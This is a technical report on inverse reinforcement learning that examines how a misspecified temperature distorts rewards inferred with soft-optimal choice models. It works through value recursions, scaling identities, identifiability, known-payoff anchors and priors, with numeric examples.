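# How a wrong temperature distorts rewards inferred with soft-optimal models of sequential choice

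## Background: inferring rewards from noisy sequential choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent was pursuing from a record of its behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which dealt with optimal behaviour. Real behaviour is usually only roughly optimal, so most later methods assume an agent that chooses well but noisily. A single number, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. Researchers have to choose or estimate it, and very often they set it to 1.

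Engineers infer rewards to train machines on them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published case, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips and then used to recommend routes. Economists infer rewards to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has tried, for example how Danes would buy cars if Denmark cut its very high tax on new ones. Both groups apply the reward outside the data it was inferred from, so an error in it can carry over to new situations.

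The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The horizon is the number of steps, which may be infinite. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that a policy may need to change as a finite horizon runs out, but with an infinite horizon the number of remaining steps is always the same, so the policy can depend on the state alone.

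An optimal agent maximises its expected discounted reward. This model is poorly suited to inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any data. For most other rewards, each state has a single best action. People often choose other actions, and one such choice gives the whole record a probability of zero under that reward.

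### The softmax rule and its temperature

In a single decision with no later steps, an agent that follows the softmax rule (multinomial logit in economics) with temperature α picks action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

Suppose the two available rewards are 1 and 0.5. The odds for the better action are then exp(0.5/α), where α is the temperature. At α = 0.5 the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. At α = 0.1 they are about 148 to 1, and at α = 5 they are barely better than even. The agent is an ordinary optimiser near zero temperature and picks almost at random when the temperature is very high.

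The log-odds are the difference in reward divided by the temperature, 0.5/α. Doubling α and both rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an observer who sees the 73% can recover only this ratio. They would infer a reward gap of 0.5 if they assumed a temperature of 0.5, and a gap of 1 if they assumed a temperature of 1. If the assumed temperature is α̂, the only error in the inferred gap is that it is scaled by c = α̂/α.

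### Entropy and the soft Bellman backup

Knowing what a softmax agent maximises helps extend the rule to sequences. The entropy of a policy at a state, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the agent's choices are. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log 2, about 0.693, if the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability.

A softmax agent maximises expected value plus α times entropy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this for α = 1, and the same argument works for general α. Let x(a) be the value of action a, and suppose the agent chooses probabilities q(a), summing to 1, to maximise Σ q(a)x(a) + αH(q). Setting the derivative to zero gives x(a) − α log q(a) − α − η = 0, where η is the Lagrange multiplier for the sum constraint. So q(a) is proportional to exp(x(a)/α), which is the softmax rule. Substituting this into the objective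 gives its maximum, α log Σ exp(x(a)/α).

In a sequential problem the value of an action includes what comes after it. The soft Bellman backup is the pair of equations

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V at the next state)

with the sum running over actions. V is the soft value of a state: expected reward plus α times the entropy of the agent's choices, from here on. The agent applies the softmax rule to Q instead of to the immediate reward. The only change from the ordinary Bellman recursion is that the log-sum-exp expression stands where the maximum used to be, and as α goes to zero the maximum comes back. With a finite horizon one computes V backwards from the last step. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, repeating the backup converges to a unique answer.

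A two-step case can be worked out by hand. In the first state, the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, or continue, which gives a reward of 0 and always leads to a second state. There it faces the earlier choice between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and then the process ends. Let α = 0.5, with no discounting.

The soft value of the second state is 0.5 × log(exp(2) + exp(1)), or 1.157. The definition gives the same number, because the agent's expected reward is 0.866 and the entropy of its choice is 0.582, and 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.582 = 1.157. In the first state, stopping has a value of 1 and continuing has a value of 1.157, so the log-odds of continuing are 0.157/0.5 and the agent continues 58% of the time. The soft value of the first state is 0.5 × log(exp(2) + exp(2.313)), or about 1.431.

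An ordinary optimiser would be indifferent here, since the most it can get is 1 either way. The soft agent leans towards continuing because that leaves it another choice to make, and the model assigns positive value to having that choice.

### Where the model came from

The example has three complete paths, with total rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5. The agent follows them with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%, in proportion to exp(total reward/α). Historically, this path-by-path description of the model came before the recursion.

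In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the route choices of 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh. They used GPS traces covering over 100,000 miles, collected in twelve weeks, and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average counts. The team chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match these averages. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time.

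The formula in that paper contains no temperature. The learned costs had no units, so the team made them readable by converting them to seconds, using a fixed speed of 65 miles per hour for interstate driving.

A given road always leads to the same place, but many actions have random outcomes. The 2008 paper handled these with an approximation, here called the trajectory model, which multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of its outcomes and assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising causal entropy while matching the features yields the soft Bellman backup, with an ordinary average over chance outcomes. The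 resulting maximum causal entropy model agrees with the trajectory model when transitions are deterministic.

Fitting the model means searching for reward weights under which the modelled agent collects the same features, on average, as the real one. In the procedure Gleave and Toyer describe, the analyst guesses the weights, runs the backup, computes the expected feature counts, shifts the weights towards features that the data contain more of than expected, and repeats. For a reward that is linear in its features, this is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed actions. The temperature stays fixed throughout at the value the analyst chose.

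Economists derived the same equations earlier, from different assumptions. In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's models of one-off choice to sequences, a field now called dynamic discrete choice. In these models, each action carries an extra payoff, called a shock, that the agent sees and the researcher doesn't. The agent always takes the action with the largest sum of Q and shock, so its choices look random only to the researcher. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a long right tail) with scale α and mean zero. Then the largest sum also follows a Gumbel distribution, and its mean is the soft value, α log Σ exp(Q/α). The probability that a given action has the largest sum is its softmax probability. If the shocks have some other mean, every value shifts by a constant and the choices don't change.

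Kang proves that the two formulations have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over everything an observer can record, so they cannot be distinguished from states and actions alone. They differ in what α means. In the economists' version, α is the size of the payoffs the researcher cannot see, in the same units as the reward, and the entropy term is the average shock the agent receives on the action it takes. (The agent takes an unlikely action only when that action's shock is large.) Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy for its own sake. Gleave and Toyer treat the noise as a way to model random mistakes. On that reading, the 0.291 in the example looks odd, because it is a bonus for a future in which the agent will make a mistake 27% of the time, and some models leave it out.

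### What behaviour leaves open

Even someone who knows the temperature exactly cannot fully determine the reward from behaviour. In a state with n actions, the choice probabilities give only n − 1 independent log-odds, but there are n rewards to infer, so one number per state remains undetermined.

Potential shaping describes the gap. It takes any function φ of the state and adds to each reward φ(s) minus γ times the expected φ at the next state. This raises V(s) and every Q(s,a) by φ(s). The differences between actions don't change, so the policy doesn't either. In the example, if φ is 0.3 in the second state and zero elsewhere, the second-state rewards become 1.3 and 0.8, the reward for continuing becomes −0.3, and the value of continuing remains 1.157.

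For a fixed environment and a known temperature, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour only if they differ by shaping, apart from changes at state-action pairs that never occur. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterised every reward that leads to a given policy when the objective includes an entropy term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

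Many different rewards still fit the same choices. If the reward is set to α log π(a|s), the scaled logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, the model fits perfectly with a soft value of zero in every state. In the example, this gives rewards of −0.431 for stopping and −0.274 for continuing, far from the true values of 1 and 0. They are the true rewards after shaping with φ = −V. Rawat and Rust use this fit as a warning, because shaped rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the transitions change.

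Doubling every reward changes the behaviour of a soft agent at a fixed temperature, though not that of an ordinary optimiser. In the second state of the example, the soft agent would take the better action 88% of the time instead of 73%, just as if the temperature had halved.

### Notation

In this report, α is always the temperature and β = 1/α is the inverse temperature, also called the rationality coefficient. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses "temperature parameter" for a β that multiplies the values, so a higher "temperature" there means less noise. It uses α for the weight on entropy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also calls β the temperature. Economists mostly use β for the discount factor, as does econirl's software documentation in *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*.

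| Work | Temperature α appears as | β stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2010 | nothing (fixed at 1) | – |
| Gleave and Toyer | nothing (fixed at 1) | – |
| Rawat and Rust | σ | discount factor |
| Kang | λ, set to 1 | discount factor |
| econirl | τ, usually 1 | discount factor |
| *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | α | inverse temperature |

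The word "softmax" also shifts. In the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues it means the log-sum-exp value, not the choice probabilities.

Anyone who fits a model whose formula has no temperature implicitly assumes α̂ = 1. The econirl documentation gives the usual defence, that the scale is a normalisation and changing it only rescales the units of utility unless outside information fixes them. This is right for the one-step choice. In the two-step example, however, the temperature also affects the value of the second state, which is 1.157 at α = 0.5 and 1.474 at α = 1 with the same rewards. This raises the question of whether assuming the wrong temperature makes the inferred reward wrong only in its units.

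## Choosing the value recursion: where temperature enters

The models in this section share the softmax rule and the definition of Q. They differ only in the equation that computes a state's value V from its Q-values. That equation determines whether the temperature only adds noise to the agent's choices or also changes which states the agent prefers to reach, so it is the first thing to write down when working out how a wrong temperature affects a fit.

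The simplest version sets V to the largest Q-value, as an ordinary optimiser would. This gives the Boltzmann model on optimal values, in which V doesn't depend on α. The soft Bellman backup sets V to α log Σ exp(Q/α) instead. A third version, here called the averaged backup, weights each Q-value by the probability that the agent will choose that action. V is then the reward the agent can expect to collect given its own noise, with no entropy bonus. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used this version in *Human irrationality* to simulate noisy people.

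### One choice, three recursions

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Direct" gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. "Junction" gives nothing immediately and leads to a second state with four actions, each of which gives 0.5 and ends the process. Transitions are deterministic and rewards are not discounted.

With optimal values, the junction is worth 0.5, because that is the most the agent can get there. The log-odds for direct are 0.5/α, so the agent goes direct with probability 0.99 at α = 0.1 and 0.62 at α = 1. A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together, but direct is always more likely.

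With the soft backup, the junction is worth α log(4 exp(0.5/α)), which simplifies to 0.5 + α ln 4. The log-odds for direct are therefore

(1 − 0.5 − α ln 4)/α = 0.5/α − ln 4.

Since ln 4 is about 1.386, these log-odds reach zero at α ≈ 0.36. The agent prefers direct below that temperature and the junction above it. The probability of direct is 0.97 at α = 0.1 but only 0.29 at α = 1. It keeps falling towards 0.2 as the temperature rises, because rewards then have little effect on the soft agent's choice. It picks almost evenly among complete paths, and four of the five go through the junction.

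The averaged backup gives the same result as optimal values here. All four actions at the junction yield 0.5, so their average is 0.5 however noisy the agent is.

The flip comes from the constant ln 4. The odds for the soft agent's choice are exp(1/α) to 4 × exp(0.5/α). The temperature divides the rewards but not the 4, which is the number of options. Measured in reward, the bonus for having four options is α ln 4, or 0.14 at α = 0.1. At α = 1 it is 1.39, which is larger than any reward in the example. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 while keeping the rewards at 1 and 0.5 therefore reverses the model's prediction. Multiplying both rewards by ten would restore it, but that isn't an option if the rewards are known payments.

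### When the later options are unequal

The averaged backup differs from optimal values whenever the agent can make a mistake that reduces its reward. If the four actions at the junction give rewards of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0, an agent that chose perfectly would now go to the junction.

| Recursion | P(direct) at α = 0.1, four equal options | at α = 1 | P(direct) at α = 0.1, one good option | at α = 1 |
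|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Soft backup | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Averaged backup | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

In the new version, the three recursions are indistinguishable at the low temperature, but at α = 1 they value the junction differently. The averaged agent expects to miss the good option there 47% of the time, which cuts the junction's value to 0.63. It therefore leans towards direct, as it does whenever α is above about 0.44. The soft agent will miss the good option just as often, but the entropy bonus more than makes up for the loss and raises the junction's value to 1.84. With optimal values, the junction is still worth 1.2, as if the agent would choose perfectly once there.

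Raising the temperature therefore makes the junction more attractive in one model and less attractive in another, even with the same rewards and the same softmax rule. So when the assumed temperature is too high, the direction of the error depends on the recursion.

### The averaged backup can have two solutions

With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, the repeated soft backup converges to a single solution, and so does the backup for optimal values. This is because both are non-expansions, meaning that V changes by no more than the largest change in any Q-value.

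The averaged backup lacks this property. At the junction with rewards of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0 and α = 0.5, adding 0.01 to the best reward raises the averaged value by about 0.012, because the best action now has a higher reward and the agent also chooses it more often. Over many steps, such amplification can outweigh the discounting.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a process with two states and two actions in which two different sets of values satisfy the averaged recursion at γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55 (a temperature of about 0.06). A standard learning algorithm run on this process moved back and forth between the two sets and never settled. They also tested 200 randomly generated processes, of which 8 failed to finish the repeated backup within 1,000 rounds and 3 had more than one solution.

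That is a small share, but it matters for inference. If one reward and one temperature produce two policies, the data have two likelihoods under that reward, and which one the analyst gets depends on the starting values of the computation. In Asadi and Littman's example there are two solutions only over a range of β, so near the edge of that range a slight change in the assumed temperature can make the predicted behaviour jump. Chan and colleagues repeated the backup until the values changed by less than 0.001, which finds a solution but can't show that it is the only one. A finite horizon avoids the problem, because one pass backwards from the last step gives exactly one solution.

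### Mismatched noise and entropy weight

The soft Bellman backup uses the temperature twice. It divides the Q-values in the softmax rule, and it multiplies the entropy in the value, which is easier to see when the value is written as an average:

V = Σ π × (Q − α log π).

Papers that fix α at 1 can drop it from both places. Anyone who later adds a rationality coefficient β to the softmax must also put 1/β in front of the logarithm, which is easy to miss.

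*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a robot assumes the wrong β. Its formula for demonstrations, as printed, has β in the softmax but no factor on the logarithm, so entropy has a weight of 1 at every β. In the original example, with four equal options, the junction is then worth 0.5 + ln 4, or 1.886, whatever β is. The log-odds for the direct option are β × (1 − 1.886), or −0.886β.

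At β = 1 the printed formula agrees with the proper soft backup, and the agent goes direct 29% of the time. At β = 10 the agent goes direct 97% of the time under the proper backup, but only about 1 time in 7,000 under the printed formula. Raising β should make the agent better at pursuing reward. Under the printed formula, it instead makes the agent almost always take the action that earns half as much, because the formula adds 1.39 to that action's value just for leading to four options.

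For any entropy weight w, the log-odds of choosing direct are (0.5 − w ln 4)/α. The weight alone determines which action is more likely, and α affects only how strongly the agent prefers it. Setting w = α gives the soft backup, and w = 0 gives the averaged backup.

The mismatch causes two other problems. First, raising a reward can lower a state's value. At β = 10, raising one of the junction's four rewards from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the junction's value from 1.89 to 1.29, because the agent chooses the better action more often and so loses entropy, which the formula overweights. Second, doubling every reward while halving β changes behaviour under the printed formula, though not under any of the three proper recursions. Starting from β = 1, it moves the log-odds from −0.89 to −0.19.

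This may be only a typesetting error. The paper's appendices don't restate the value with the missing factor restored, but the printed equation doesn't establish what the experiments' code computed, so we can't conclude that the results were affected. The problem can't arise in the paper's models of people who compare two trajectories or stop a robot partway, because those formulas contain no value recursion.

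### Which recursion describes people?

The answer depends mostly on what the noise is.

If the randomness in the agent's choices comes from payoffs that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't, as in the economists' version of the model, the soft backup is correct and the temperature belongs in the value. For example, a driver at a junction of four otherwise equal roads can see which one is clear and take it. Being able to choose gains the driver α ln 4 on average, where α is the temperature, and the soft backup includes that gain.

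Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, point out that an agent whose options carry hidden payoffs always wants more options, however bad they are, because any of them might have a large enough hidden payoff to be worth choosing. They contrast this with agents who make mistakes when choosing, overlook things or find deciding burdensome, all of whom might prefer a shorter menu.

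The soft backup also requires the hidden payoffs to be independent. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The soft backup with α = 1 gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the two overlapping routes are minor variants of each other, it is more sensible to give the separate route 1/2 and each variant 1/4. The same problem arises at the junction if its four actions are four lanes of one road. An analyst could just as well record them as a single action, and the bonus of α ln 4 would vanish although nothing about the road or the driver had changed.

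If the noise is error, as Gleave and Toyer treat it, the bonus is hard to defend. The choice between the other two recursions then depends on whether people foresee their own mistakes. Someone who does will avoid a junction with one good exit and three bad ones, as the averaged agent does. Someone who plans as if they will always choose correctly, and then slips, fits the Boltzmann model on optimal values. That model seems reasonable for a driver who follows a precomputed route and sometimes misses a turn, but less convincing for someone who has made the same mistake many times and could have learned from it.

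Fudenberg and Strzalecki proposed a family of models that includes the soft backup and has a parameter κ for aversion to choice, which can be estimated from data. The models subtract a penalty from the value of each state, κα log n in the notation used here, where n is the number of actions. The log-odds for direct become 0.5/α − (1 − κ) ln 4. Setting κ = 0 gives the soft backup. At κ = 0.5 the flip moves up to α ≈ 0.72, and at κ = 1 there is no flip. An agent with κ = 1 gains nothing from a duplicate option and prefers not to have options that are worse than average.

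Every value of κ gives the same softmax probabilities in a one-step choice, so one-step data cannot identify κ. Sequential choices can help identify it because κ affects how much the agent likes a state with many options and when it prefers to decide. With κ = 0 the agent enjoys making decisions and, because of discounting, wants to make them early, while with κ of 1 or more it puts them off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki argue that, to the extent that people tend to postpone decisions, this is a reason to allow a positive κ.

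Computer scientists arrived at the case κ = 1 separately. Subtracting α log n from the soft value leaves α times the log of the average of exp(Q/α), which Asadi and Littman call mellowmax. They proved that it is a non-expansion and suggested it for inverse reinforcement learning. Mellowmax adds no bonus for the number of options, and its recursion can't have two solutions, but the value still depends on temperature. For the junction with rewards of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0, it falls from 1.2 near zero temperature to the average, 0.3, at very high temperatures.

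Knies and colleagues found some evidence that real drivers are averse to choice. They added the penalty to a soft backup on a road network and estimated κ from GPS records. Their model predicted routes about as well as other recursive models, so its fit alone isn't a strong reason to prefer it. The penalty also corrects for overlapping routes, so a positive κ could come from that overlap instead of from drivers disliking choice.

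Closing a road would be a more direct test. Under the soft backup, removing one option at a junction makes every remaining route more likely. But with enough aversion to choice, closing an exit can make the junction more attractive and draw drivers away from other routes. In a six-route example that Knies and colleagues computed with κ = 1, closing one of three roads at a junction makes each route that avoids the junction 8% less likely.

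On balance, the soft backup is the best-founded choice when people plausibly respond to things the analyst can't see and the options are really distinct. Its bonus for having more options has little justification when the noise is mostly error or when the list of actions divides up what people can do arbitrarily.

### Finding the recursion in a paper or a codebase

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its value recursion, so it is better to check the equation for V. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses "Boltzmann rational" for a softmax on optimal Q-values. Chan and colleagues use the term for the averaged backup, citing the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, although the recursion in that paper has the log-sum-exp. Ghosal and colleagues use it for a model with soft values.

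In code, the line that reduces an array of Q-values to one number per state determines the value recursion. A maximum over actions gives optimal values, and a log-sum-exp gives the soft backup. A sum of probabilities times Q-values gives the averaged backup. If the line also subtracts a multiple of the log-probability from each Q-value, it gives the soft backup instead, and the multiplier should equal the temperature.

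When the code is hard to follow, a small test shows which value recursion it uses. The test computes the value of a state with α set to 0.5 (β to 2). The state has four actions with rewards of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0, and each action ends the process.

| Rule for V | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| Optimal values | 1.20 |
| Soft backup | 1.32 |
| Averaged backup | 0.94 |
| Softmax at α = 0.5, entropy weight left at 1 | 1.70 |
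| Soft backup minus α log n (mellowmax, κ = 1) | 0.63 |

The rewards have to be unequal, because with equal rewards we can't see the difference between optimal values and the averaged backup. The temperature also has to differ from 1, since a mismatched entropy weight has no visible effect at α = 1.

Some libraries, such as imitation, a Python library for learning from demonstrations, have no temperature setting. Its documentation describes one function as the soft Bellman backup for a finite horizon, following Ziebart's PhD thesis. The class that fits the reward accepts a discount factor but no temperature, which fixes α̂ at 1. The test still works if one divides the rewards by 0.5 first. A soft backup should then return 2.64, which is 1.32 divided by 0.5. In econirl, the fitting module imports a component named SoftBellmanOperator, and the same test can confirm that it computes a soft backup.

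## Testing whether the error is only one of scale

A wrong temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward if the true temperature is constant, the value recursion is right, and the reward can take any scale. This may seem odd after the junction example, where changing the temperature reversed the agent's preference.

### The scaling identity

Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number c also multiplies every soft value by c and leaves the policy unchanged.

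To prove it, let V be the soft value for reward r and temperature α, and put cV into the backup for reward cr and temperature cα:

cα log Σ exp((c·r(s,a) + γ × expected c·V)/(cα)) = c × α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = c·V(s)

The factor c cancels inside the exponential but remains as a multiplier outside it, so cV solves the new backup. This solution is unique when γ is below 1. The Q-values also scale by c, so Q divided by temperature doesn't change, and neither do the softmax probabilities. With a finite horizon, the same argument works backwards from the last step, provided that any value assigned to the end state also scales by c.

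Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, prove the identity without the recursion. Multiplying both r and α by c multiplies the expected discounted sum of r − α log π by c for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. They needed the result to sort 140 migration tracks of white storks by the birds' preferences and by how randomly the birds moved. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games with noisy players.

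Now suppose the agent has reward r and temperature α, the analyst has enough data to know its policy π exactly, and the analyst assumes α̂. With c = α̂/α, the reward c·r fits perfectly. Other rewards do too, but Cao and colleagues proved that at temperature α̂ they all have the form

α̂ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next state),

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the soft value. The true reward has this form with α in place of α̂ and V in place of v. Multiplying it by c gives α̂ log π(a|s) + cV(s) − γ × (expected cV at the next state). Every fitted reward therefore equals c·r plus potential shaping, with φ = v − cV.

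### Why the junction example doesn't contradict this

The soft agent at the junction takes the direct route 97% of the time at α = 0.1 and 29% of the time at α = 1. Both figures assume the same reward, but an analyst who is fitting a reward lets it vary.

Someone who observes the 97% and assumes α̂ = 1 will infer rewards of 10 and 5, or a shaped version of them, because the reward gap then grows by the same factor as the bonus for having four options. The policy responds nonlinearly to temperature when the reward is fixed, but here the fitted reward changes to offset that response completely.

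This justifies the common step of setting α to 1 "without loss of generality", as *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) does. The step is safe as long as nothing else in the model has the units of reward.

The proof works for the log-sum-exp and for any other rule in which multiplying the Q-values and the temperature by c also multiplies V by c. Optimal values have this property, and so do the averaged backup and the soft backup with a penalty for choice aversion. The averaged backup may have several solutions, in which case they all scale. A softmax with the entropy weight left at 1 does not have the property, because that weight is a fixed amount of reward.

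### The ordering of policies

Since the inferred reward is off by a factor and by shaping, it should still rank policies correctly. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards have the same ordering of policies if, whenever one policy earns more expected discounted reward than another under the first, it also does under the second. This happens exactly when the rewards differ by a positive factor, by shaping, and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. (The last only arises when the reward depends on the next state.)

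Their theorem for the Boltzmann model on optimal values shows that an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature still infers a reward with the right ordering, however large the mistake. A second theorem shows the same for the maximum causal entropy model. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the agent's reward, for instance because people take more care when more is at stake overall, as long as the temperature doesn't vary from state to state.

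Both theorems also have an "only if" half, which means that neither model preserves the ordering under any other kind of misspecification. In particular, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can make the optimal policies of the inferred reward differ from those of the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering, contrary to what was presumed in the 2023 paper. They measure the distance between two rewards by shaping each to the smallest possible size, scaling both to length 1, and halving the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards give the same ordering, and 1 means they are opposite. With a wrong temperature, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is always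 0. With a wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, no bound below 0.5 holds for all rewards, and at 0.5 the two scaled rewards point 60 degrees apart. The same is true of arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities.

Repeating the derivation above with an assumed discount factor γ̂ shows where the difference comes from. Up to shaping, the fitted reward is

c·r(s,a) + c(γ − γ̂) × (expected V at the next state).

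The temperature error multiplies the whole reward, while the discount error adds a term that depends on V alone. Shaping the true reward can make V arbitrarily large without changing the agent's behaviour, so even a tiny γ − γ̂ can produce a term that outweighs the rest. This is the worst case over all possible rewards, and the error will be much smaller for many ordinary ones. Still, an analyst who worries about the temperature but picks γ = 0.99 out of habit is probably overlooking the more serious source of error.

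The theorems assume that states and actions are finite, that the agent can reach every state, and that the analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. They also assume that the recursion, transitions and discount factor are right, and that the ordering applies to that same environment.

If the analyst considers only some rewards, the definition of robustness also requires that one of them can reproduce the observed policy at the assumed temperature. Rewards that are linear in a set of features, with unrestricted weights, meet this condition because c times a linear reward is still linear. Rewards with a fixed length or an upper bound may not meet it, and then the theorems don't apply.

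### What breaks the identity

The identity can fail if anything measured in units of reward stays fixed when α̂ changes, such as a known payment, a value assigned to the end state, the width of a prior or a limit on the size of rewards. It also fails if the true temperature differs between states, because then there is no single c.

#### Known payoffs

Economists often remove the freedom of shaping by fixing the reward of one action in each state, typically doing nothing or keeping the status quo. Call this action a† and its reward g(s). The fitted reward must have the form

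c·r(s,a) + W(s) − γ × (expected W at the next state)

for some function W. The anchor determines W. Both the true and the fitted reward for a† equal g(s), so

W(s) = (1 − c)·g(s) + γ × (expected W at the next state after a†).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for someone who always takes a† and receives (1 − c)·g each time. So W is (1 − c) times the value of always taking a† when the reward is g.

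If g is zero everywhere, W vanishes and the fitted reward is exactly c·r. Rust's model of engine replacement used a zero anchor of this kind. (If a† really gives some other reward, the fit returns c times a shaped version of the truth. The anchor is then wrong, but the temperature adds nothing worse than a factor.)

A non-zero anchor is different. In the two-step example from the background, the agent has a temperature of 0.5 and can stop or continue to a second choice. Suppose the analyst knows the payment for stopping and the payment of 0.5 for the worse of the later actions, and has to infer the other two payments.

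| Reward | True value | Fit at α̂ = 0.25 | Fit at α̂ = 0.5 | Fit at α̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (known) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Better later action | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Worse later action (known) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three fits reproduce the agent's choices perfectly. But the inferred reward for continuing is 0.5 − α̂, so its sign depends on the assumed temperature. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 will infer a reward of −0.5 for continuing, a penalty half as large as the reward for stopping, when the true reward for continuing is zero.

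The W terms are potential shaping, so strictly the error is only one of scale, and the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for fixed transitions and discounting, the difference in value between two policies doesn't depend on the anchor, so a wrong temperature only multiplies that difference by c. But people add anchors to read off individual rewards or to use them in another environment, and both uses require the shaping to be right too.

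The same paper allows more general anchors, which fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. The formula for W carries over, with that policy in place of a†. The paper suggests that the averages could come from separate data on outcomes, such as the results of standard medical care. These outcomes come in natural units, but the paper sets the temperature to 1 by absorbing a known scale into the reward, so the outcomes also have to be divided by that scale before they can serve as anchors. Skipping this step amounts to assuming that the temperature is exactly one unit of outcome.

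In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 1 in the environment where they observe the expert. They point out that rewards are then in units of that temperature and that the temperature in the new environment must be interpreted relative to it. The anchors must also be converted to these units.

One anchor per state is consistent with the data for any α̂. Additional known payoffs usually conflict with the data when α̂ is wrong, so they are useful for estimating the temperature.

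#### Priors and penalties

Most practical fits combine the likelihood with a penalty on the reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as the average log-likelihood minus the penalty, which can favour smooth or sparse rewards. The most common penalty is the sum of squared weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

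Let the reward be linear in its features with weights θ, and write θ = α̂u. By the scaling identity, the likelihood depends only on u. The penalty for a prior with standard deviation σ is

Σθ²/(2σ²) = α̂² × Σu²/(2σ²).

Doubling the assumed temperature therefore makes the penalty four times as strong relative to the same data.

If the penalty shrank every weight by the same proportion, this would still be an error of scale, but it doesn't. Near the best-fitting value u*, the log-likelihood falls off roughly as h(u − u*)²/2, where h measures how much evidence the data contain about that feature. Ignoring interactions between features, the penalised fit is

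u = u* × h/(h + α̂²/σ²).

The weights of features with plenty of evidence hardly change, while those of features with little evidence shrink a lot. For example, drivers might care equally about travel time, which matters on every trip, and about avoiding ferries, which they rarely have the chance to take. In this example, both true weights and the true temperature are 1, σ = 1, and h is 100 for travel time and 1 for ferries.

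| Assumed temperature α̂ | Inferred weight, travel time | Inferred weight, ferries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.30 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 50 |

Without the prior, both weights would equal α̂ in every row. With it, the ferry weight is half its true value even at the correct temperature, which is the prior's intended effect. At α̂ = 3, the drivers seem to care nine times as much about time as about ferries. Collecting more data raises h and weakens the effect, so the theorems above, which assume unlimited data, don't cover it.

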